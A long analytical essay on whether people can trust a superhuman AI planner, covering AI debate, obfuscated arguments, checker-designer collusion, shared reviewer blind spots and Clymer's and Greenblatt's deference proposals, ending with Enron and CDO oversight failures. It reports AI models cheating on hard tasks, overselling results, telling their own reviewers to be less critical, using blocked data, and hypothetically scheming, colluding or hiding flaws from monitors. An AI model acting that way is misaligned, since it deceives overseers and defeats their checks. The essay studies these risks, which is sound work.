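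In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that this kind of questioning is extraordinarily powerful. His theorem is written

IP = PSPACE.

IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle by interactive proof in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it took. Even if the prover is hostile and has unlimited computing power, the verifier will almost certainly catch a lie.

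This would end the trust regress for any question with an exact mathematical form. The question of whether a plan will kill a billion people has no such form. People could give it one by writing down a world model and asking what the plan does in that model, but the answer would be only as good as the model.

### Letting two AI systems argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method intended to work for questions in ordinary language as well. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

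"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, advising a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but doesn't need to, because each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other left out.

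A debate can also settle a huge question by following one line of argument. Suppose Alice states the number of primes below about a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After forty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Debate relies on an opponent who knows where the lie is, whereas an interactive proof uses random questions to catch it. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE.

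"AI safety via debate" also reports a small test of the idea. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose the pixels. However, neither debater could lie about a pixel, and debaters who argue about a plan's effects can rarely point to anything so definite.

Debate assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other could not refute. It also assumes that the judge will decide the final point correctly. Debaters can check a long prediction by narrowing their dispute to a single step, but only if each step has one correct result. If chance affects the steps, a dishonest debater can choose a plausible result at every step and still reach an outcome that is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues left this problem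 open, and a plan that depends on how thousands of people happen to react would have many such steps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debater can use the transcript to reveal information it should not.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the experiments described in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, people played both the debaters and the judge, often arguing about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found that they could build long arguments containing a fatal mistake without knowing where it was themselves, and the rules could not stop this tactic.

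For example, a quick test shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it has none picks some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If the debaters keep dividing the range, almost every part the judge looks at will contain no factor. This is called an *obfuscated argument*.

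Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument is much easier to follow. But they thought they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they were studying. An honest argument can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right. They concluded that debate may help people check arguments too large to read unaided, but that many important decisions would need arguments too large or fragile even for debate.

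*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a version of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computing power. This requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. Such an argument can be too long even for an AI system to produce, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the short debate but give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gains points if she is right, and more when Bob's error is large.

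Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, nine of them true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false part. Now he can give each part a 10% chance of being false and still say that the whole claim is false, because one part must be. Alice can't gain much from a flaw that she can't find either, because whichever part she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is then only ten percentage points out. If she splits that part the same way, he will be only about one point out.

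Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob exists who can match any dishonest prover on average, using computing power comparable to hers. But the procedure for constructing him requires the right answers in advance, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produced such a Bob.

For an honest prover to win, the question must meet some demanding conditions. It must be possible to break it down into claims that the prover can answer, ending in ones that people can judge. The argument must also be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts produce only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most

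ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies did, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, and each step is wrong 10% of the time but no two are ever wrong together, the argument always fails, so ρ is 10. The difference grows quickly with the length of the debate. Over five rounds, training needs roughly ρ⁵ debates before it gets a useful signal, or about 1,000 for the studies and 100,000 for the ten steps.

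An unstable argument loses even if it is sound. This rule errs on the side of caution, but it could rule out many superhuman plans. The claim that a string of DNA does nothing harmful, for example, depends on every part of the string, so doubt about any part casts doubt on the whole claim. An honest planner could therefore be unable to win approval for a harmless string unless it found a more stable argument. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is useful for training an AI system but less reassuring to people who must decide about a single pivotal act.

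### A supervisor trained alongside the planner

Debate needs at least one honest system that can keep up with the planner. In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, told Christiano he doubted that people could build such a supervisor. He argued that the planner would eventually have to propose complicated and dangerous plans to end the acute risk period. Nobody could safely train the supervisor on such plans, so he questioned whether its judgments would still be reliable.

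Christiano asked how the planner could handle such plans if the supervisor could not, since nobody could train the planner on them either. In his scheme, the two are parts of the same model and learn from the same data. The planner learns to propose actions that people, with AI help, judge to have good consequences, and the supervisor learns to answer questions accurately. Alfour suggested several ways the planner might gain new abilities, but Christiano did not think any of them explained why the supervisor would not improve as well.

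His question weakens the assumption that any available reviewer must understand less than the planner. But a reviewer that understands a danger may not report it. Christiano said his own research was about cases where the planner implicitly knows something about a plan's consequences and the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. Barnes and Christiano explain that when people don't know the right answer, training tends to reward whatever sounds plausible to them. So a supervisor could learn to give plausible but wrong answers even if it is part of the same AI as a planner that has the right ones.

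### A bargain between designer and checker

A separate model might not share the planner's knowledge, but it could have aims of its own. Point 35 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* describes one AI system designing tiny machines and another checking the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can confirm this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains by approving the design, even though the two have never exchanged a message.

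The essay also gives a simpler version for readers who find this too exotic. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. That superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A checker clever enough to find the code will also see what it stands to gain. The humans who set the two systems against each other can't take part in the bargain, because they can't read the code reliably.

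This makes it hard to choose a checker, since a weak one may not understand the design and a more capable one may be able to join the conspiracy. Drexler, whose open agency model relies on separate critics, replies that such conspiracies are fragile. Developers can use many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, restrict how they communicate, prevent them from remembering past dealings, and reward any that report a problem. A single honest report is then enough to expose the conspiracy. If ten checkers each had an 80% chance of joining, and decided independently, all ten would join only about 11% of the time.

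But ten copies of one model would not decide independently. They would probably all accept a given offer or all refuse it, which puts the risk back near 80%. Systems from different developers would be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text with similar methods. Point 35 also applies only if the checker wants something the designer can give it, and a neutral predictor like the one Bengio's team hopes to build would not want half the universe. MIRI explains how two misaligned systems might cooperate but does not show that every capable checker would be misaligned.

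### Five reviewers with the same blind spot

Reviewers can fail together without any bargain. Suppose five AI reviewers read a plan that contains a serious flaw, and each misses such flaws 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

That is about one flaw in 3,000. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. Ten per cent of flaws fall in the blind spot, and nobody finds those. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining flaws, but all five rarely miss the same one. The chance that all five miss a flaw is now

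0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002, or about 10%.

Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but the group is now more than 300 times as likely to miss a flaw. Adding another hundred reviewers of the same kind would not bring the group's chance of missing a flaw below 10%, but halving the blind spot would cut it to about 5%.

These figures apply only if flaws occur by accident. A planner that knew about the blind spot and wanted to hide a flaw would put it there, and all five reviewers would miss it every time.

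People can test AI reviewers for shared blind spots by planting known flaws in plans. Suppose five reviewers each miss 20 out of 100 planted flaws. If their misses were independent, all five would almost never miss the same flaw. If all five miss the same ten, they have a blind spot in common. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of, so this test cannot reveal a blind spot that the reviewers share with the testers.

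### Three advisers, two of them liars

A few people used chess to try out the position of a reviewer with untrustworthy advisers. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a fairly weak player called Alex faced a computer program that was probably stronger than he was. He had three advisers who were better than both him and the program. One was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. They discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours.

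Alex won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice for most of the game to gain his trust, and ran out of time to betray him. At one point the liar made up a warning that Alex's queen might be trapped on a square the honest adviser had recommended. Alex played a different move, and later analysis showed that the danger was real.

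Alex said that he focused on judging moves instead of testing his advisers. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move improved his position than to think of a good move himself. In effect, he won by verifying what he could, and his trust was mostly misplaced. This is mildly encouraging, but the program played badly, and the advisers were only somewhat better than Alex.

The second game had a wider skill gap, and the player lost. He was a beginner with three strong advisers, again one honest and two lying. Late in the game, a liar urged him to take a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short, so the player took the rook and promptly lost his queen. By the end he was sure that the honest adviser was a liar. He was also confused about chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars, so the skill gap may not have been the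 main cause of his defeat. The organiser never ran a third game, and two games can't settle how people would cope with superhuman advice.

### What AI reviewers miss now

AI systems already review each other's work, and some of the problems appear even without a hostile planner. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very difficult tasks that they worked on alone for long periods. The models tended to oversell their results, and on the hardest tasks they quite often cheated without making that clear. Asking a separate copy to review the work helped, particularly in straightforward cases.

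But when an AI system launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that made them less critical. Reviewers also believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred, and they missed much more when he hadn't. A good review could also be a surprisingly poor sign of real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This resembles the earlier case in which an honest planner worries its reviewers by listing risks, so passing review counts against a planner.

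Greenblatt did not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He based his account on his own use and what others told him, and he gives no measured error rates. Stronger models have since come out. He put the chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what is good. Judging a plan to end the acute risk period would surely be such a task.

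The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Reviewing a superhuman plan would be harder than the work in these tests.

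Such a preference would be a problem if the reviewer were a copy of the planner. Suppose the preference raised the pass rate for harmful plans from 9% to 45% and left the rate for good plans at 90%. Someone who was 80% confident in the planner before the review would then be only 89% confident after a pass, instead of 97.6%.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on AI systems that work together. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treating that many patients would cost too much, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. In some runs one agent built the whole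 program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight other agents, all using the same underlying model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. They missed about sixteen more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the gap did not always grow with capability.

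Srinivasan and colleagues then tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They repeated each of these with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program. When they did notice that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as somebody else's. The agents had no hidden aims and were not trying to deceive anyone, so making them more honest would not have fixed the reviews.

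The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it. Teams organised this way did about as well as a single agent. Reviewers of a superhuman plan could likewise make one system responsible for the plan's overall effects, but they would then depend heavily on that system. The safety lead in the experiment was as well-meaning as its colleagues, whereas a misaligned one could use the same power to put a flaw anywhere in the plan.

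## What could justify trusting a planner, apart from reading its plans?

A homeowner who can't judge an engineer's drawings can still check whether the engineer's earlier houses are standing, watch the engineer do the calculations, and find out where the engineer trained and what the engineer would lose if the roof fell in. Developers can similarly examine an AI system's record, internal reasoning, training and incentives. If any of these is evidence of what a plan would do, the argument's fourth premise is false.

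In Carlsmith's terms, these are all ways of evaluating the process behind a plan instead of the plan itself. In one of his examples, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its claims, or can look into its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most people do some of both. In another example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because it seems Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

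Evidence about the process can also make reading the output more useful. Carlsmith imagines a manager whose checks catch an employee's innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee is trying to hide. If the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, the checks may be enough.

An invented example shows how much investigating planners can add to reviewing their plans. Suppose 1,000 planners each propose one plan. Of these plans, 800 are good, 100 contain honest but harmful mistakes, and 100 contain harm hidden on purpose. Reviewers pass 90% of the good plans and 90% of those with hidden harm, but only 10% of those with honest mistakes. About 88% of the plans they approve are good. If they skip the review and instead investigate the planners, and exclude 90 of the 100 who hid harm, about 88% of the remaining plans are good. If they do both, about 97% of the approved plans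 are good.

### A record of earlier successes

A good record supports trust only if the new task resembles the old ones and people would have noticed earlier failures.

Soares knew of no safe practice version of a pivotal act. He imagined developers training an AI system in toy environments until it stopped trying to kill everyone, but this would not have reassured him, because a misaligned system that recognised the practice runs would have a reason to behave well in them. His doubt depends heavily on his expectation that an early AGI could quickly dominate the world. In a slower transition, each task could be only a little more dangerous than the last, and the system's record on earlier tasks would be more informative.

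One reader of his post replied that an AI system's ability depends on what it learns from as well as on its design, so even an excellent design would have almost no ability if it had only ever played the video game Pong. The reader argued that some simulated society, between Pong and the real world in complexity, would be rich enough to show how an AI system treats others but safe enough to confine it. Another reader pointed out that a system that learned to help the inhabitants of a simulation might not help real people. A simulation also can't stay sealed forever, because a planner needs information about the real world to end the acute risk period.

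Recent events show how incomplete a track record can be. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI systems misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The company did not discover or disclose most of these until months later. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant software wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Anyone judging these agents in July by their known failures would have thought too well of them. The 19 cases may still be a tiny share of everything the agents did, so they don't show how often such agents misbehave.

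A record on easier tasks can also mislead. Bowkis and colleagues report that cheating and overselling seem to get worse as tasks get harder. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. Newer models have since overtaken both, which date from the first half of 2026, but a planner asked to end the acute risk period would face a harder task than any in its record. OpenAI notes that some failures appear only when models meet the full range of real-world use. Developers can learn from those failures if they are small, but that helps little with a plan that people can carry out only once.

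### Reading the planner's reasoning

Reading an AI system's reasoning could support trust only if that reasoning produced the plan and left out nothing important. Soares had doubts about this, partly because trained systems are hard to understand. He also saw reasons for an AI system's goals to go wrong by default, and too little effort to prevent it.

He also questioned whether developers could avoid the problem by building a planner's reasoning from short, human-like steps that they understood. He asked why, if such steps could combine into a design for tiny machines that perform a good pivotal act, they couldn't also combine into a design for machines that kill everyone. People might understand every step and still not know which kind of plan they had.

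One of his readers was more hopeful, because an AI system modelled on the brain would have an inner monologue that people could monitor. Someone replied that most of their own thinking never reached their inner monologue. Another reader described making approved thoughts loud while a quieter train of thought ran behind them, and expected to get much better at this with a weekend's practice. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, told Soares that understanding a system's thinking was probably the only plausible way to become highly confident that its training was safe.

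Reading an AI system's reasoning can sometimes help people judge whether to trust it. Many systems now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In one case Forlini describes, an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had blocked its request. Its chain of thought contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. A second AI system that graded the work did not consistently flag the behaviour. Although the doubts were written in plain English, OpenAI did not discover or disclose the case until months later. Bowkis and colleagues write that misalignment is often easy to catch at present because models write out their intentions, but they doubt that this will last once models surpass people.

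People can read a model's internals correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) imagines somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal. Researchers inspect the model and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that they found no attempt at deception and decides to trust the answer. But the model made no prediction about whether people would be happy, so its answer isn't evidence either way.

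### Passing the buck

In February 2025 the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer set out conditions under which people could rely on AI systems for work they could no longer oversee. He called this "passing the buck". He wanted AI agents to replace human safety researchers once they were about as good as the best of them, and then work out how to build superintelligence safely. He asked whether this would be safer than keeping people in charge, rather than safe in any absolute sense, because human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and sabotage things.

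Developers could judge the agents' ability much as they judge job applicants, by giving them work to do. It is harder to tell whether the agents would be as safe in use as they had seemed in tests. Clymer gave four arguments that developers could use, alone or together, to support the claim that they would be.

- **The agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way.** They behave well in tests, developers have good evidence that they aren't pretending, and the real work is similar to the tests. As the work gets harder, the agents develop harder tests for one another.
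- **The agents can't escape automatic controls, even if they are misaligned.** AI systems watch each other, so any agent that wants to misbehave first has to win over the rest. Clymer compares them to Romanians under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who stayed in power for nearly a decade after most of the country had come to hate him.
- **More human research would add little.** Under human supervision, the agents do the equivalent of several years' research on whether to pass the buck, and conclude that people should. Reviewers sample the records for sabotage, and testers plant some to measure how much the reviewers catch.
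- **The agents have incentives to behave as safely as people would.** Developers give them different goals, so that one agent gains little if another seizes power, and stop them from making deals.

The argument from automatic controls supports limiting what the agents can do. Clymer expects such limits to fail eventually, but he hopes the agents will have built better-aligned successors by then. The argument about further research depends on people recognising sabotage in work as good as their own, so, as usual, it is hard to know how often a hostile planner's work would pass.

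Incentives could justify trust if the planner would lose more by causing harm than it could gain. This is often why people trust engineers, who may lose their licence if a house falls down. But a penalty deters only someone who expects others to be able to impose it. If a pivotal plan gave its planner control of the world's computers, there might be nobody left who could punish the planner. Developers also can't tell what would count as a loss unless they know what the planner values. Clymer recommends incentives as an extra layer of defence.

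### Teaching an AI what its teachers don't know

Knowing how a planner was trained would help if developers also knew that good behaviour on tasks they could check would carry over to tasks they couldn't. Carlsmith suggests testing this in stages. If people can check answers to physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an AI system on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second level is some evidence that the system will manage the third, unless it is deliberately misleading them.

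Yudkowsky thought Clymer had missed this problem. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to give them good ones. In his hypothetical example, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy wants an AI in 2020 that will honestly say whether the funder's forecast of AGI around 2050 is groundless, but it has only its own writing to train the AI on. Whenever it runs an essay contest for criticisms of its views, its judges give the prize to someone who says that the risk from AI is even smaller than the funder thinks. If the same judges mark the AI's answers, the AI will learn to reassure them too.

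Clymer answered with a chain of small steps. Developers first create an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher, such as Yudkowsky, doing three months' work. Several copies of it then build and check a simulation that can do six months' work, which builds one that can do twelve, and so on. Eight doublings would turn three months into 64 years. Because each simulation is only slightly more capable than the last, its builders mainly have to make sure it isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing other goals while pretending to be aligned.

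One worry is that small faults will build up. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving the researcher's good qualities, all eight steps would preserve them only about 66% of the time. Clymer replied that faithful simulations would look for faults and repair them, so a slightly faulty one might recover. He acknowledged that he didn't know whether they could.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could safely take even the first step, because an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. He compared the later steps to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted that the people at the start could not control the simulations at the end, but argued that the people could still trust those simulations because each simulation would have had good reason to trust the next.

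Another participant asked what developers should do when they caught a system scheming. Training it until the signs disappeared would probably just make it better at hiding. Someone suggested discarding the system and training a new one by a different method. Suppose half of the available methods produce schemers, and a detector flags 80% of schemers and 10% of honest systems. If developers choose methods at random and discard every flagged system, about 82% of the systems that pass will be honest, however many they discard. That share falls if they start choosing methods because the resulting systems pass the detector.

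Clymer later said the chain was mainly an illustration, and that he expected developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with clear answers. A few days after the exchange, Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, explained how this might avoid Yudkowsky's problem. People would grade how an AI changes its mind in response to evidence, rather than whether they agree with its conclusion. They would choose questions on which they had no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. To test the result, they could withhold everything written after 2020 from the AI and see whether it rediscovered later research.

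This partly answers the essay contest example, because judges can recognise careful reasoning on neutral subjects and hope it carries over. But Clymer says the method fails if the AI is already scheming, and developers would need separate research to rule this out. Good conduct may also fail to carry over even if the AI isn't scheming. One reader of his original proposal imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of a country's economy and ruins it. The musician's kindness was sincere, but it had not required any judgment about economics.

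### Choosing an expert without being one

Wentworth thinks the main weakness of such schemes is the person who commissions the work. He begins his essay with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth says such a client probably wouldn't have hired a real expert, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from charlatans. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who thought American cars were ugly because people with bad taste ran the car companies and couldn't recognise a good designer.

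Developers of an AI system are like clients who choose which behaviour to reward instead of whom to hire. If they can't tell expert writing on alignment from a good imitation, they will sometimes reward the imitation. They can't correct this by trial and error, because they won't know that anything is wrong. Wentworth advises learning more about aligning systems smarter than people, since even a partial understanding should make developers harder to fool.

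A later reviewer of his essay replied, much as Christiano had, that ideas are easier to check than to invent. The reviewer argued that if people could never recognise a correct solution to alignment, even a person who found one could not convince anybody. The reviewer thought developers might get some value from AI advice if they moved slowly and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

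People also choose experts well in fields they don't understand when the results are easy to see. A patient can prefer the surgeon whose patients survive. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that researchers who make AI more capable have visible results, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers have to rely more on fallible judgment. So Wentworth's objection is strongest when a client has to choose a planner for something nobody has done before, which is also when the client most needs help.

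### How good must the first AI be?

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes deference as an arrangement in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and choosing a strategy, while people keep authority over long-term questions of value. He thinks the first systems have to be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so, but don't have to be perfect. He calls this condition the *Basin of Good Deference*. He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to reach.

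He would hand over to the least capable systems that could do the job, roughly at the level of top human experts. Smarter systems would be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and the expert-level ones would already be fast. If they worked thirty times as fast as people, they would do two and a half years of work in a month.

Greenblatt estimates, with a question mark, that systems with a good start and a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as a month, have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. The overall chance that deference goes well also depends on getting that good start. If developers had only an even chance of one, the route he describes would succeed about 45% of the time. For most of his discussion, he also assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty, and with anything else that would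 make tests highly misleading. He says deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and buying more time would be much better.

Once scheming is no longer a concern, he would rely largely on tests of behaviour. Developers would use those tests to improve the systems, while taking care not to produce systems that did well only on the tests. But the systems would have to do work that nobody could check, such as deciding when it was safe to build a more capable successor. Developers would still be relying on good behaviour in the tests carrying over to that work.

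### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Reviewers can keep the power to reject a plan and still lose control over what happens. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI system could do them serious harm if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the AI in practice decides what happens, even if a human formally approves it. The draft compares this to a kingdom where a child is legally king, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the mind of his grand vizier.

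It can make sense to trust someone without handing decisions over to them. A charity's board might find a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it or resist being fired, but who would take the charity in a direction it didn't want. The board could trust this candidate and still refuse to let them run the charity. The AI Futures Project expects those in charge of AI to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. People would then still be slowing AI systems down with their approvals after those systems had become able to take over.

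One reader objected that it is hard to say when trust has been handed over. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how many separate systems share the power. This is a reasonable objection to treating the handover as a single event, but it matters less for a reviewer with one superhuman plan. If the planner could have hidden a catastrophe in that plan, the reviewer hands over trust by approving it. A reviewer who approves whatever the planner proposes has handed over the decisions as well.

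Greenblatt commented on the draft that handing over trust may be a good idea even when there is a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. A government might reasonably approve a plan from a planner it considered 60% likely to be trustworthy if it thought doing nothing was more dangerous. That danger would be a reason to take the risk, but it wouldn't make the planner more trustworthy.

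The fourth premise is therefore too strong, since people can have evidence about a plan that doesn't come from reading it. But the planner's record, a view of its reasoning, and knowledge of its training and incentives are evidence about the planner. They bear on the plan only by giving people reasons to trust whoever made it. Clymer and Greenblatt largely accept that approving such a plan amounts to trusting its planner, and they try to say when that trust would be justified.

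## What happened when boards and regulators approved finance they did not understand?

Company boards, investors and bank regulators often approve specialists' plans that they only partly understand. When the result is bad enough, official investigators gather the documents and question the people involved. Their reports on Enron, the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis and a $6.2 billion loss at JPMorgan Chase show in unusual detail what these reviewers checked and what they took on trust.

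### Enron's finance chief on both sides of the table

Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Its code of conduct forbade employees to profit from firms that did business with the company, but the board exempted the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, so that he could set up and run private partnerships that did. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the board approved the exemption on June 28, 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

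The first deal concerned shares in an internet company that Enron had bought for $10 million and that were now worth about $300 million. Enron had already reported the gain as earnings, so it would have to report a loss if the price fell. Managers told the board that Fastow's partnership would provide a *hedge*, an arrangement in which somebody else bears the loss. The hedge would cost Enron nothing, and the partnership would pay Enron $50 million.

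In 2000 Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale with entities called the Raptors. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the result of an inquiry set up by Enron's board, explains that the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock. If Enron's investments lost value, the Raptors would pay Enron with stock that Enron had given them. This was like buying fire insurance from a company whose only asset was a claim on the house. Enron's investments and its stock then fell together, and the hedges failed. William Powers told a U.S. Senate hearing that Enron had overstated its earnings by more than $1 billion in 15 months, and that over 70% of the earnings it reported for that period were not real.

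The directors could have checked much of this. Many had considerable expertise in accounting and finance. In notes from a May 2000 meeting, the company secretary wrote that the first Raptor "does not transfer economic risk". In April 2001 the finance committee saw a chart showing that if Enron's share price fell from about $60 to $40, the company might have to hand over some 35 million shares.

Enron's directors trusted that the deals were fair to the company and that Fastow was earning a modest amount from them. The board relied on senior managers to review each deal, but two of those managers considered only narrow points, and the company's president later testified that he hadn't known that reviewing them was his job. In at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides worked for Fastow. The audit committee's yearly reviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the committee had only a single page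 for the first review, which described each deal in ten words or fewer. Nobody on the committee asked for the approval forms, which were usually a few pages long.

Fastow gained most from this. In October 2001 he told two directors that he had made $45 million from the partnerships. One of them, Charles LeMaistre, wrote "incredible" next to the total. A year earlier, LeMaistre had asked a staff member for information about executives' outside income, without naming Fastow, and let the matter drop when he didn't receive it. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had also billed $5.7 million for advice on these and related deals, on top of its usual fees.

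Several warning signs required no knowledge of accounting to spot. The hedge was free, although somebody was supposedly taking on a large risk. Fastow said he spent three hours a week on a business that had brought Enron $2 billion in six months. Above all, he could profit by negotiating a worse deal for Enron, his employer. An Andersen accountant wrote in May 1999 that the idea was terrible even "setting aside the accounting".

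Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 Enron directors, all of whom denied that the board had failed in its duties. They said that managers and auditors had hidden the problems. This was partly true, since managers had not told them, for example, how profitable the partnerships were. But the subcommittee concluded that what the directors did know should have made them ask for the rest. Enron is therefore weak evidence about plans that reviewers can't understand, because the directors could have understood most of this one. It is better evidence that people may not try very hard to understand a plan when they like the planner and the results look good.

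### Safe securities made from risky ones

A *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, is a bundle of loans or other debts sold in slices. Investors in the top slice get paid first, and investors in the bottom slice bear the first losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, part of its 2011 report to the US government, describes how banks used CDOs to sell the weaker slices of mortgage securities, which few people wanted. The banks pooled many of these slices, cut the pool into new slices, and obtained the highest rating, triple-A, for most of the resulting CDO.

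Suppose ten bonds each have a 10% chance of failing, and the top slice loses money only if at least five fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 600. If the bonds all fail together or not at all, it is 1 in 10. An investor could examine every bond, correctly estimate its risk at 10%, and still underestimate the top slice's risk by a factor of 60 by wrongly assuming that the failures are independent.

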